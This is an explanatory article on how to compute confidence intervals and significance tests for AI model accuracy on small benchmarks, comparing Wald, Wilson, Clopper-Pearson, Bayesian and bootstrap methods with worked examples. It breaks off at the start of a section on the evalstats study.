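# Comparing AI model accuracy on small sets of benchmark questions

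## What accuracy on a small set of questions can show

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with known answers that researchers use to test AI models. The usual result is a model's accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly. Many accuracies are calculated from very few questions. According to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), the AIME, an American mathematics competition, has 15 problems, and FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics, has about 300 across 23 categories, some with fewer than three.

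Suppose one model answers 18 of 30 questions correctly and another answers 21. Their scores are 60% and 70%, a 10-point gap that comes from only three questions. The two might have tied if three of the questions had been different, or if the first model had made a few more lucky guesses. How much the gap can show depends first on what the reader wants to learn from the scores.

### Questions as a sample

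People who read a benchmark score "almost never care about those particular items", according to *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab. Someone choosing a model for chemistry work wants to know how well it will answer chemistry questions in general, including those not in the benchmark. The statistical framework in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore treats the benchmark questions as random draws from a very large, unseen population of similar questions. The model's true accuracy is its average over that population. The observed score is an estimate of that average, and may be too high or too low depending on which questions were drawn.

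Sometimes only accuracy on the fixed set of questions matters. If a licensing authority publishes every question in its driving theory test and tests candidates on nothing else, a candidate only needs to know their accuracy on that list. A list of open mathematical problems is similar, since nobody treats those problems as stand-ins for others. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives another example, the audit of an item bank or a corpus. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all similar questions "generalized accuracy". According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of that publication,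 some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Ye treats a comparison of two models on the same problems as a question about those problems only, whereas Miller treats it as a question about the wider population of problems. The two positions are compatible because "Model B did better on these 30 problems" is a different claim from "Model B is better at this kind of problem", which is what leaderboard readers usually conclude.

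The population view has its own weakness, because benchmark authors rarely draw questions at random. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested models on the most recent public problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. They took every eligible problem from one window of time, so they call the population view an idealisation. The formulas for chance error account for an unlucky draw but not for a question writer's preference for one sort of problem, and adding more questions from the same writer would not remove that preference.

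### The standard error

Let p be a model's true accuracy in the population. Each question scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. The variance of a single score, meaning its average squared distance from p, is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

For n independent questions the variances add, so the number of correct answers has variance np(1 − p). Accuracy is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimated accuracy and the true value:

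$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Nobody knows p, so in practice the analyst puts the observed accuracy in its place.

| Questions (n) | Standard error at 50% accuracy | Standard error at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.2 points | 8.9 points |
| 30 | 9.1 points | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 1.8 points |

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so going from 20 questions to 500, which is 25 times as many, cuts it to one fifth. For the two models with 30 questions each, the standard errors are 8.9 points at 60% accuracy and 8.4 points at 70%, each nearly as large as the 10-point gap in accuracy.

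This number combines two kinds of chance variation. Data noise comes from which questions happened to be in the subset, the set of questions behind a score. Prediction noise comes from the model, which may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Miller works out a case in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance per question is then 1/12 from the choice of questions and 1/6 from the model's answers. These add up to 1/4, which is p(1 − p) at 50% accuracy. On 30 questions, this gives 5.3 points of data noise and 7.5 points of prediction noise. The square root of the sum of their squares is the 9.1 points in the table.

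A reader who cares only about the 30 fixed questions can ignore the data noise. If the model also gives the same answer on every run, its score on those questions has no sampling error. Real models can be much steadier than Miller's invented one. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 problems, and on average a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. For claims about new problems, roughly three quarters of the variance of a typical model's single run came from the choice of problems, at least on this benchmark and at the low randomness setting the researchers chose.

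### Intervals, p-values and the 5% convention

The usual 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This gives 42% to 78% for the model at 60%, and 54% to 86% for the model at 70%. The method relies on the central limit theorem (the "CLT" in the title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper). Under this theorem, averages over many independent questions follow a bell-shaped normal curve, with 95% of the curve within 1.96 standard errors of the centre.

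The "95%" describes the procedure. If researchers drew a new set of questions many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true accuracy. The share that actually do is the method's coverage. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists as a common error the claim that the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying between 42% and 78%, because any one interval either contains the true value or does not. Experience seems to do little to prevent such errors. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how people read statistical results. In one, only about 2% of 562 Dutch students and researchers recognised that six statements about an interval were all false.

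What matters for the puzzle is an interval for the gap. Take the simplest case, in which each model answered its own 30 questions from the same pool. This is an independent comparison, a comparison of scores from different questions. The errors in the two scores sometimes cancel and sometimes compound, and on average their squares add:

$$SE_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}.$$

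If two models score 60% and 70% on 30 questions each, their standard errors are 8.9 and 8.4 points, and the standard error of the gap is 12.2 points. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −14 to +34 points. With 500 questions for each model, the same scores would give a standard error of 3.0 points and an interval from 4 to 16 points.

A significance test uses the same numbers to calculate how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the true gap were zero (the null hypothesis). This probability is the p-value. For a gap of 10 points with a standard error of 12.2, it is about 0.41, so gaps of this size would be common between two equally accurate models. The p-value is not the probability that the models are equally accurate, because the calculation assumes that they are. It also depends on every other assumption about how the questions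 were selected.

Researchers conventionally call a result "statistically significant" when p is at or below 0.05. The statistician Ronald Fisher made this cut-off famous in the 1920s. *Null hypothesis significance testing*, a short tutorial, quotes his explanation that 1 in 20 corresponds to 1.96 standard errors, "or nearly 2", and that it is "convenient to take this point as a limit". A 1926 passage in *Inappropriate Fiddling with Statistical Analyses to Obtain a Desirable P-value* shows that he was content for others to draw the line at 1 in 50 or 1 in 100. If the analyst computes the p-value and the 95% interval for the gap from the same standard error, p falls below 0.05 exactly when the interval excludes zero.

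A non-significant difference between two models does not show that they are equally accurate. The interval from −14 to +34 points includes zero, but it also includes 20, and the best estimate of the gap is still 10 points. Thirty questions are too few to tell a tie from a large lead. Lytsy and colleagues report that 39% of a group of Australian students read a non-significant result as "no effect" when they saw test results, compared with 13% when they saw confidence intervals. This is a good reason to report the interval, although some readers will still make the mistake. Arguing that two models are about equal requires a different tool, such as the equivalence test that Halsey (2025) recommends in *Saying 'no' with confidence*. The analyst chooses the largest gap that would not matter, say 5 points, and tests whether the data rule out anything larger. These data do not, because the interval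 is 48 points wide and includes much larger gaps.

### Two models, two categories, or a gap that changes

Benchmark tables invite three different comparisons, and the right standard error is not the same for each.

The most common comparison is a paired one, between two models on the same questions. The formula for independent scores usually overstates the error in the difference between their scores, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. An unlucky draw of questions therefore lowers both scores and partly cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language account of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question scores of leading models on popular benchmarks. A paired test accounts for this correlation by comparing the models question by question. If the two models in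 the puzzle answered the same 30 questions, the error is probably smaller than 12.2 points, but the two percentages alone are not enough to work out by how much.

A reader may instead compare one model's accuracy in two categories. The questions differ, so the independent formula applies. If a model answers 24 of 30 physics questions and 18 of 30 chemistry questions correctly, the gap is 20 points with a standard error of 11.5. The 95% interval runs from −3 to +43, so even a gap this wide is not statistically significant at the 5% level. When the categories differ in size, the smaller one mostly determines the standard error of the gap. At 50% accuracy, a category of 20 questions has a standard error of 11.2 points, and comparing it with a category of 500 gives 11.4, so adding questions to the larger category would barely improve the comparison.

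Such a comparison is also easy to misjudge by eye, because a difference can be significant even when the intervals overlap. Greenland and colleagues give the example of 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, which overlap although the test for a difference yields p = 0.03. For independent scores, the difference is significant if the 95% intervals do not overlap, and it is not significant if one interval contains the other's central estimate.

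The most demanding comparison asks whether the gap between two models differs by category, for instance whether model A's lead over model B is larger in geometry than in algebra. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it amounts to a difference of differences. Since each gap has its own error, the errors add once more:

$$SE_{\text{difference of gaps}} = \sqrt{SE_{\text{gap 1}}^2 + SE_{\text{gap 2}}^2}.$$

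Here is an invented case with 30 questions per model in each category, again with separate questions for each model.

| | Model A | Model B | Gap | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 11.7 | 0.01 |
| Algebra | 70% | 60% | 10 points | 12.2 | 0.41 |
| Geometry gap minus algebra gap | | | 20 points | 16.9 | 0.24 |

Model A's lead is significant in geometry and not in algebra, but this doesn't establish that its advantage is specific to geometry. Testing the difference between the two gaps gives p = 0.24, with an interval from −13 to +53 points. If both models had answered the same questions, each gap would have a paired standard error, which would probably be smaller, and the two standard errors would still combine in the same way. When all four scores are equally uncertain, the difference between the gaps has twice the standard error of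 a single score, so estimating it as precisely as a single score takes four times as many questions in every cell of the table.

Researchers in other sciences have long made the mistake of comparing two p-values instead of testing whether the effects differ. *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* describes a well-known experiment in which the hormone oxytocin had a significant effect on money transfers in a game of trust (p = 0.04) but not in a game of pure risk (p = 0.98). The researchers concluded, without making that test, that oxytocin specifically affects trust. Even results with very different p-values may not differ significantly from each other. A 2019 post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052*, compares p = 0.2, which almost everyone would dismiss, with p = 0.005, which most would call strong evidence. The estimates are 1.3 and 2.8 standard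 errors from zero, so they are 1.5 standard errors apart. For two identical experiments, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 times that of either estimate, so the difference is only about 1.1 times its own standard error.

### Where the simple formula fails

These calculations assume that there are many unrelated questions, that each model answers each question once, and that the analyst chose a single comparison in advance. Small benchmarks often don't meet several of these conditions.

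The standard error formula can give absurd results on tiny samples. A model that answers all 20 questions correctly gets a standard error of zero, as if its accuracy were certain. Other kinds of interval work better in such cases. Related questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found a standard error about three times the simple one after allowing for the grouping. Zhou and colleagues had five runs of each of 99 problems. Counting these runs as 495 separate questions gives an interval about half as wide as it should be for claims about new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for claims about those 99 alone.

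A real gap in accuracy between categories can still be misleading if one category has harder questions. NIST estimated that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, were harder than the physics and biology questions for the 22 models it tested. A low chemistry score on GPQA-Diamond may therefore reflect harder questions more than a weakness in chemistry.

The last failure comes from making many comparisons. Ten models make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally accurate, testing each pair at the 5% level would still flag a difference in about two pairs on average. For this reason, Greenland and colleagues include among the assumptions behind any p-value that its small size was not the reason for presenting it.

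## Twenty tool-use tasks: an interval for one small score

Many AI models can use tools, which are functions they call to look something up or carry out an action. *Benchmarking Agent Tool Use* (2023), a post by the agent software company LangChain, introduced several small tests of this skill. One test gives a model 26 tools, each of which types one letter of the alphabet, and asks it to type a word. The model passes if it types the word correctly and then stops. The words range from "a" and "cat" to "keyboard" and "communication". GPT-4 failed this seemingly trivial task on "aaaa", typing four a's and then four more.

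Bowyer and colleagues reanalysed the results of nine models from that period on the same 20 words and computed the usual 95% interval for each score. They name GPT-4, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B as models whose intervals extended outside the possible range of 0% to 100%. Their chart also shows the opposite fault, an interval that shrinks to a single point. They found both faults again in the intervals for newer models' scores on 15 AIME problems from 2025.

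The error bars in LangChain's own charts extend one standard error either side of the score, so they are about half as long as a 95% interval. For a model with 17 of 20 correct, the bar runs from 77% to 93%, and a reader who took it for a 95% interval would think the score nearly twice as precise as it is.

An interval can't account for some problems with these scores. LangChain reports that frequent internal errors during this test caused a large drop in the performance of agents based on OpenAI's models. LangChain's *Benchmark All Tasks*, a later version of the benchmark code, counts a task with no recorded result as wrong. The word list also contains both "aaa" and "aaaa", which are hardly independent questions. The intervals below treat the 20 words as independent draws from a larger pool, and account only for chance in which words were drawn and in how the model answered.

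### Four intervals

Let k be the number of correct answers out of n, so that the observed accuracy is p̂ = k/n. Statisticians call the usual interval the Wald interval:

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}.$$

The normal-approximation interval is weak because it estimates the standard error from the observed accuracy. When a model scores far above its true accuracy by luck, the estimated standard error is too small. At 17 of 20, the standard error is 8.0 points and the interval runs from 69% to 101%. At 20 of 20, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 100%.

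The Wilson interval, which E. B. Wilson published in 1927, uses the same normal curve but a different standard error. It tries out every possible true accuracy p and asks whether the observed score would be surprising if p were correct. The standard error in this check comes from p, the accuracy on trial, and not from the score. The interval keeps every p that satisfies

$$|\hat{p}-p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

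Take a score of 17 of 20, or 85%. If the true accuracy were 65%, the standard error would be 10.7 points. The score would be 20 points away, or 1.9 standard errors, so 65% stays in the interval. If the true accuracy were 95%, the standard error would be only 4.9 points. The score would be just 10 points away, but that is 2.05 standard errors, so 95% drops out. The interval therefore reaches further down than up. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval. With z = 1.96, they are

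$$\frac{\hat{p}+\frac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}} \pm \frac{z}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}.$$

The centre of this interval is close to the accuracy the model would have if it had answered four more questions and got two of them right. For a score of 17 out of 20, the centre is 79% and the interval runs from 64% to 95%. For 20 out of 20, the term under the square root is no longer zero, and the interval runs from 84% to 100%.

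The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, does without the normal curve and uses the exact probabilities of each number of correct answers. Its lower end is the accuracy at which a model would get k or more questions right only 2.5% of the time. Its upper end is the accuracy at which a model would get k or fewer right only 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025.$$

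For 17 of 20, these accuracies are 62% and 97%. When every answer is correct, the upper end is simply 100%.

The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believes about the accuracy before seeing any answers. The simplest choice is the uniform prior, which treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the results to give an updated distribution, the posterior. With a uniform prior, the posterior belongs to a standard family called the Beta distributions:

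$$p \mid k \;\sim\; \text{Beta}(k+1,\; n-k+1).$$

The two added 1s mean that the uniform prior counts as one extra right answer and one extra wrong answer. For 17 of 20, the posterior is Beta(18, 4). The usual 95% credible interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end, which gives 64% to 95%. If the prior is reasonable, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval. People often wrongly interpret a confidence interval this way.

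| Interval | 17 of 20 correct | 20 of 20 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 69.4% to 100.6% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 64.0% to 94.8% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 62.1% to 96.8% | 83.2% to 100% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 63.7% to 94.6% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

The Wilson and Beta intervals nearly agree, although they are derived differently. The Clopper-Pearson interval is a little wider than both. Cutting the Wald interval off at 100% would hide its impossible upper end but leave its lower end about five percentage points too high. It also wouldn't change the interval for the model with a perfect score, whose true accuracy could easily be 90%, since a model with that accuracy gets all 20 tasks right about one time in eight.

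### How often the intervals contain the truth

The test of an interval method is its coverage. For a given true accuracy, coverage follows from the probabilities of the 21 possible scores. A model with a true accuracy of 95% will get all 20 questions right 36% of the time, and each time the Wald interval will be the single point 100%, which excludes the true accuracy. With a few rarer misses included, the Wald interval's coverage is 64%. At the same accuracy, the Wilson and Beta intervals have 92% coverage and Clopper-Pearson has 98%.

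No method can reach exactly 95% coverage at every accuracy, because coverage jumps each time the true accuracy crosses the end of one of the 21 possible intervals. Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least 95% everywhere, but its intervals are usually wider than necessary. Wilson and Beta are designed for 95% coverage on average and fall below it at some accuracies.

Bowyer and colleagues measured this average in a simulation. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each accuracy, they generated 200 sets of right and wrong answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 sets in all. They computed the intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how often each one contained the true accuracy.

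The Wald interval contained the true accuracy far less often than its stated level, which the researchers call "a fairly catastrophic failure". Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval's coverage averages about 92.2% for accuracies spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to the stated level at all four sizes, while Clopper-Pearson contained the true accuracy too often. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the observed results, did about as badly as Wald. The researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds, and the standard errors of the results were around a tenth of a percentage point, so random variation in the simulation does not explain the shortfall.

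Much of the shortfall comes from perfect scores and zero scores. If every true accuracy is equally likely, then so is every score from 0 to n. With three questions there are four possible scores, and two of them, 0 and 3, produce a Wald interval of zero width, so average coverage is at most 50%. The maximum is 82% for 10 questions, 94% for 30 and 98% for 100. At 100 questions, these two scores account for about 2 of the 2.8 percentage points of the Wald interval's shortfall.

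Analysts often adjust for small samples by replacing 1.96 with a larger number from Student's t-distribution, which is 2.09 for 20 questions. If a model has a perfect score, the interval still has zero width because the standard error is zero. The t-distribution also assumes that the estimated spread of the scores is unrelated to their average, whereas for right-or-wrong answers the average determines the spread. Bowyer and colleagues found that the Wald interval is wider than necessary for the coverage it achieves, so stretching it until it covered the true accuracy 95% of the time would make it longer than Wilson's.

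### When is a sample large enough?

Miller recommends the interval that did so badly in this simulation. His first recommendation is to calculate standard errors from the central limit theorem and extend the interval 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, which gives the Wald interval when answers are marked right or wrong. He makes this conditional on "a large number of questions", and Anthropic's summary of his paper refers to evaluations with hundreds or thousands. Both sides agree that the method works for a typical score on thousands of unrelated questions. They disagree about benchmarks with tens or hundreds of questions, and about whether the Wald interval should be the default.

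One of Miller's examples, the programming benchmark HumanEval, falls in this range with 164 problems. If a model solves 137 of them, or 84%, the Wald interval runs from 77.9% to 89.2% and the Wilson interval from 77.1% to 88.4%. The endpoints differ by less than a point, which is unlikely to change anyone's conclusion. If a model solves 162, the Wald interval runs from 97.1% to 100.5% and the Wilson interval from 95.7% to 99.7%. The highest error rate in the Wald interval is then 2.9%, compared with 4.3% in the Wilson interval, and that difference could matter to someone who wants to rely on the model.

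So the number of questions alone does not determine whether the normal approximation is safe. Bowyer and colleagues make a similar point in reply to the view that the usual method is good enough in practice. They accept that it works when its assumptions hold, but argue that the alternatives are safer, just as easy to apply, no worse on large samples and much better on small ones. They add that this matters all the more because whether a given n is large enough depends on the context and is hard to know in advance. They say they chose the phrase "few hundred datapoints" in their title to avoid implying a fixed cut-off.

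Their formula for when the interval leaves the possible range supports them. The upper end passes 100% when the share of wrong answers is above zero but below

$$\frac{1}{1+n/1.96^2}.$$

This share is 16% on 20 questions and 2.3% on 164, which is three mistakes in both cases. On any benchmark with at least 14 questions, even one with 5,000, a model that makes one, two or three mistakes gets a Wald interval that passes 100%. With 5,000 questions the excess is less than 0.02 percentage points, so it does little harm. But the number of mistakes is a better guide than the number of questions to whether the normal curve fits, and strong models make few mistakes on older benchmarks.

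The best argument for Miller's approach is that it extends easily. His standard error also works for scores with partial credit or averages over several runs, and he adapts it to related questions and to comparisons between two models. The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson formulas apply only to a single set of independent right-or-wrong answers. Bowyer and colleagues acknowledge that few such ready-made formulas exist for more complicated designs, where they recommend Bayesian models instead. They also report that the normal approximation is inadequate for small samples when questions are grouped or when two models answer the same questions.

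For one model's score on independent questions, though, the Wald interval's only advantage is familiarity. SciPy, a standard Python statistics library, computes the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals in one line of code each. With many questions and a middling score, Wilson gives almost the same interval as Wald, so an analyst who always uses Wilson never has to decide whether the sample is large enough for Wald.

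### Does the prior decide the answer?

Critics of Bayesian methods object that the result depends on the prior, which the analyst chooses, and with 20 questions this is a serious concern. Suppose an analyst is already convinced that a model's accuracy is around 83% and uses a Beta(100, 20) prior. This prior carries about as much weight as 120 questions, so it outweighs the data. After 17 correct answers out of 20, the interval runs from 77% to 89%, less than half the width of the interval from the uniform prior. A pessimist with an equally strong Beta(20, 100) prior, centred on 17%, would get an interval from 19% to 34% from the same answers.

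Bowyer and colleagues avoid such priors for this reason. They note that an informative prior can tighten the interval, but it gives the best results only if it matches the truth, which analysts rarely know. They use the uniform prior throughout, so that the benchmark results determine the interval as far as possible.

The uniform prior is still an assumption, and the main simulation favored it because the researchers drew the true accuracies from a uniform distribution. Under that condition, a 95% Bayesian interval must have an average coverage of 95% at every sample size. The close match in the simulation is therefore weak evidence of how the interval performs when the prior is wrong.

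To find out, the researchers kept the uniform prior in the analysis but changed how they generated the true accuracies. In three experiments, the true accuracies clustered around 50%, 83% and 17%, following Beta(10, 10), Beta(100, 20) and Beta(20, 100) distributions. In three more, the true accuracy was fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%, with 3,000 simulated data sets for each. When the true accuracies clustered, the mismatch tended to make the Bayesian intervals too wide, but this effect faded quickly as the number of questions grew. Coverage was generally at least as high as the Wald interval's and often better, especially on small samples.

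This answers the objection for the uniform prior, at least over the range of accuracies that the researchers tried. The objection still stands for a strong prior that turns out to be wrong, because every analysis used the uniform one. The fixed accuracies also stopped at 95%, and the Beta interval can miss the true accuracy above that. For a perfect score on 20 questions, its upper end is 99.88%, because it always leaves out the top 2.5% of the probability. If a model's true accuracy is 99.9%, the interval misses it whatever the score.

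The highest-density interval from the same posterior avoids this. It contains the most probable 95% of accuracies instead of leaving out equal shares of the probability at both ends. For 20 of 20, it runs from 87% to 100%. The Wilson interval also reaches 100% for a perfect score and needs no prior, so it is the simpler choice for a model that may be close to perfect.

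## How the bootstrap performs on small samples: a 2026 simulation study

The Wilson interval needs a count of right and wrong answers to independent questions. Many other statistics, such as a median score, have no ready-made interval formula, so analysts often use the bootstrap for them. The bootstrap works on any statistic a computer can calculate, so many people also use it for plain accuracy. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) identifies the simplest bootstrap interval and the Wald interval as the most common choices in practice and finds them the least accurate of the methods compared.

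### Efron's algorithm

An analyst with one set of questions would like to know how much the score would vary across other sets of the same size. Writing many new sets is usually too expensive. The statistician Bradley Efron proposed drawing them from the existing set instead. For a model's accuracy on n questions, the algorithm in Efron (1979), *Bootstrap Methods*, works like this:

1. Put the n marked answers in a pool and give each the same chance, 1/n, of selection.
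2. Draw n answers from the pool, putting each one back before drawing the next. The result is one resample.
3. Calculate the accuracy of the resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The number of resamples is B.

Because each answer goes back into the pool after it is drawn, some questions appear more than once in a resample and others do not appear. With 20 questions, a resample leaves out about seven on average. The standard deviation of the accuracies from the B resamples estimates the standard error of the score. The simplest 95% interval, the percentile interval, runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of those accuracies.

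Step 4 is a simulation, and Efron points out that it is only one way to find the answer. Right-or-wrong answers don't need it. If the model's observed accuracy is p̂, each draw is correct with probability p̂, so the number of correct answers in a resample, K*, follows a binomial distribution:

$$K^* \sim \text{Binomial}(n, \hat p).$$

The standard deviation of K*/n is the ordinary standard error. For plain accuracy, the bootstrap therefore gives the same standard error as the Wald interval, but with more computation. Both are zero for a perfect score.

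### Seventeen of twenty, with unlimited resamples

Take again a model with 17 of 20 correct. The binomial distribution gives the results that an analyst would get from infinitely many resamples.

| Correct answers in the resample | Accuracy | Share of resamples at or below this accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 65% | 2.2% |
| 14 | 70% | 6.7% |
| 19 | 95% | 96.1% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% |

The running total passes 2.5% at 14 correct answers and 97.5% at 20, so the percentile interval runs from 70% to 100%. The Wilson interval for the same score runs from 64% to 95%. The percentile interval is too high at both ends because it uses only the distribution of scores for a model whose true accuracy is exactly 85%, which has a longer tail on the low side. The Wilson method tests which true accuracies could plausibly have produced a score of 85%. Those accuracies also extend further below 85% than above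 it, but by a different amount.

When a model answers all 20 questions correctly, every resample scores 100%, so the interval has no width, whatever the value of B. At a true accuracy of 95%, the percentile interval therefore has the same 64% coverage as the Wald interval.

### The number of questions and the number of resamples

An interval "from 10,000 resamples" sounds like an interval from a large sample. But n, the number of questions, determines how much the results can show about new questions, whereas B only determines how accurately the computer carries out step 4. The error from a finite B is easy to calculate. If a share q of all possible resamples falls below some value, the share in B resamples has a standard error of

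$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{B}}.$$

For a tail of 2.5%, the standard error of the estimated tail share is about 0.5 percentage points at B = 1,000 and 0.16 at B = 10,000. With a score of 17 out of 20, the true share of resamples with 13 or fewer correct is 2.2%. This is so close to 2.5% that with 1,000 resamples, roughly one run in four gives a lower end of 65% instead of 70%. With 10,000 resamples, this happens in about one run in 50. The larger B makes the analyst more likely to report 70% to 100%, which is still the wrong interval.

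Davidson and MacKinnon (2000), in *Bootstrap Tests*, make the same distinction for significance tests. One kind of error arises because the resamples are drawn from a distribution that differs from the true one, and the other because the number of resamples is finite. They study the second kind. A test with too few resamples loses power, meaning it detects a real effect less often. In their worst case, a test at the 1% level with 99 resamples detected a real effect 50% of the time, compared with 62% for unlimited resamples. Keeping the loss to about one percentage point took at least 399 resamples at the 5% level and 1,499 at the 1% level.

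They also propose a way to choose the number of resamples, B, during the analysis. The analyst starts with 99 resamples and roughly doubles the number until the p-value is clearly above or below the chosen cut-off, or until the number reaches 12,799. In their hardest setting, this method used about 2,000 resamples on average and disagreed with the ideal test in 0.9% of trials, compared with 2.1% for a test using a fixed 1,999 resamples.

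Bowyer and colleagues cite this paper as their reason for using 10,000 resamples throughout, but that many resamples could not compensate for data sets of only 3 to 100 questions.

Intervals need more resamples than standard errors do, because their ends depend on the few resamples in the tails. DiCiccio and Efron (1996), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, recommend about 2,000 for an interval and about 200 for a standard error. Resampling a list of marked answers takes a computer very little time, so B = 9,999 resamples is a sensible default. With this B, 2.5% of B + 1 is exactly 250, so the lower end of the interval is the 250th smallest value. An analyst can check whether B is large enough by repeating the calculation with a different random seed. If the rounded ends of the interval change, taking four times as many resamples will halve the variation. For plain accuracy, the binomial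 calculation above avoids this variation altogether.

### Corrections to the percentile interval

Statisticians have known for decades that the percentile interval can be inaccurate, and have developed several corrections. The best known is the bias-corrected and accelerated interval, or BCa. It uses the same list of resampled accuracies but moves the two points at which the analyst reads it. In place of 2.5% and 97.5%, the reading points are

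$$\Phi\!\left(z_0+\frac{z_0+z}{1-a(z_0+z)}\right), \qquad z=-1.96 \text{ or } +1.96,$$

where Φ converts a number of standard errors into a share of the normal curve. The bias correction, z₀, depends on the share of resamples that score below the original sample. It is zero if exactly half of them do. The acceleration, a, measures how quickly the standard error changes as the true value changes. If both are zero, the formula returns 2.5% and 97.5%.

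For a score of 17 out of 20, the acceleration is −0.073. The bias correction depends on how ties are counted, because 35% of resamples score below 17 and another 24% score exactly 17. Counting only the resamples strictly below 17, as in DiCiccio and Efron's formula, gives an interval from 55% to 95%. Counting each tie as a half gives 65% to 95%, very close to the Wilson interval. The treatment of ties hardly matters for continuous measurements, but with these 20 right-or-wrong answers it moves the lower end by ten percentage points.

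DiCiccio and Efron used BCa to calculate a 90% interval for the correlation between two blood-cell counts, taken a year apart, in 20 HIV-positive patients. Assuming a normal distribution, the exact interval is 0.47 to 0.86. BCa matched it to two decimal places when they drew resamples from a fitted normal distribution, whereas the standard interval was 0.55 to 0.90. When they resampled the 20 patients' data directly, as analysts usually do with benchmark questions, BCa gave 0.55 to 0.85. They caution that the small-sample advantages of these methods have been less striking without an assumed distribution.

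The studentised interval, also called the bootstrap-t, corrects for a standard error that changes from one resample to the next. For each resample, the analyst divides the change in accuracy by that resample's own standard error:

$$t^*=\frac{\hat p^*-\hat p}{SE^*}.$$

The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of t* then replace −1.96 and +1.96 in the usual formula, in reverse order. Efron expected ratios like this to bootstrap better than raw differences, and in theory the coverage error shrinks faster as n grows. But when answers are scored right or wrong, a resample with no mistakes has a standard error of zero, so its t* has no finite value. For a score of 17 out of 20, 3.9% of resamples have no mistakes, which is enough to leave the interval without a lower end. If the software discards those resamples, the interval runs from 69% to 97%.

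The smooth bootstrap adds a little random noise to each drawn value, so resamples can contain values between and around the observed ones. In Efron's version, the noise is proportional to the sample's standard deviation, which is zero when every answer is correct. So the model that answered 20 of 20 questions correctly also gets an interval of zero width under this correction.

Anglin offers a simpler fix, which is to add one invented right answer and one invented wrong answer to the pool and then bootstrap as usual. A perfect score on 20 questions becomes 21 right out of 22, so some resamples contain mistakes. The interval, calculated exactly, runs from 86% to 100%.

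| Interval | 17 of 20 correct | 20 of 20 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 70% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| BCa, each tie counted as a half | 65% to 95% | No usable interval |
| Studentised, undefined resamples dropped | 69% to 97% | No usable interval |
| Percentile with two invented answers | 64% to 95% | 86% to 100% |
| Wilson | 64% to 95% | 84% to 100% |

The invented answers pull the estimate towards 50%, as the extra right and wrong answers do in the Wilson and Beta intervals, and this effect shrinks as n grows. Anglin tested this correction on 10 to 250 cases with true accuracies from 50% to 95%, using 2,000 resamples each time, and found coverage of at least 95% throughout. The plain percentile interval rarely reached 95% coverage when the true accuracy was 95%.

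### The evalstats study

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, September 2026) contains the widest comparison of these versions on AI evaluation data. The paper introduces evalstats, a Python package that automatically chooses a statistical method for small evaluations. To decide on the defaults, Arawjo simulated evaluations with a known true score and measured how often each method's 95% interval contained that score.

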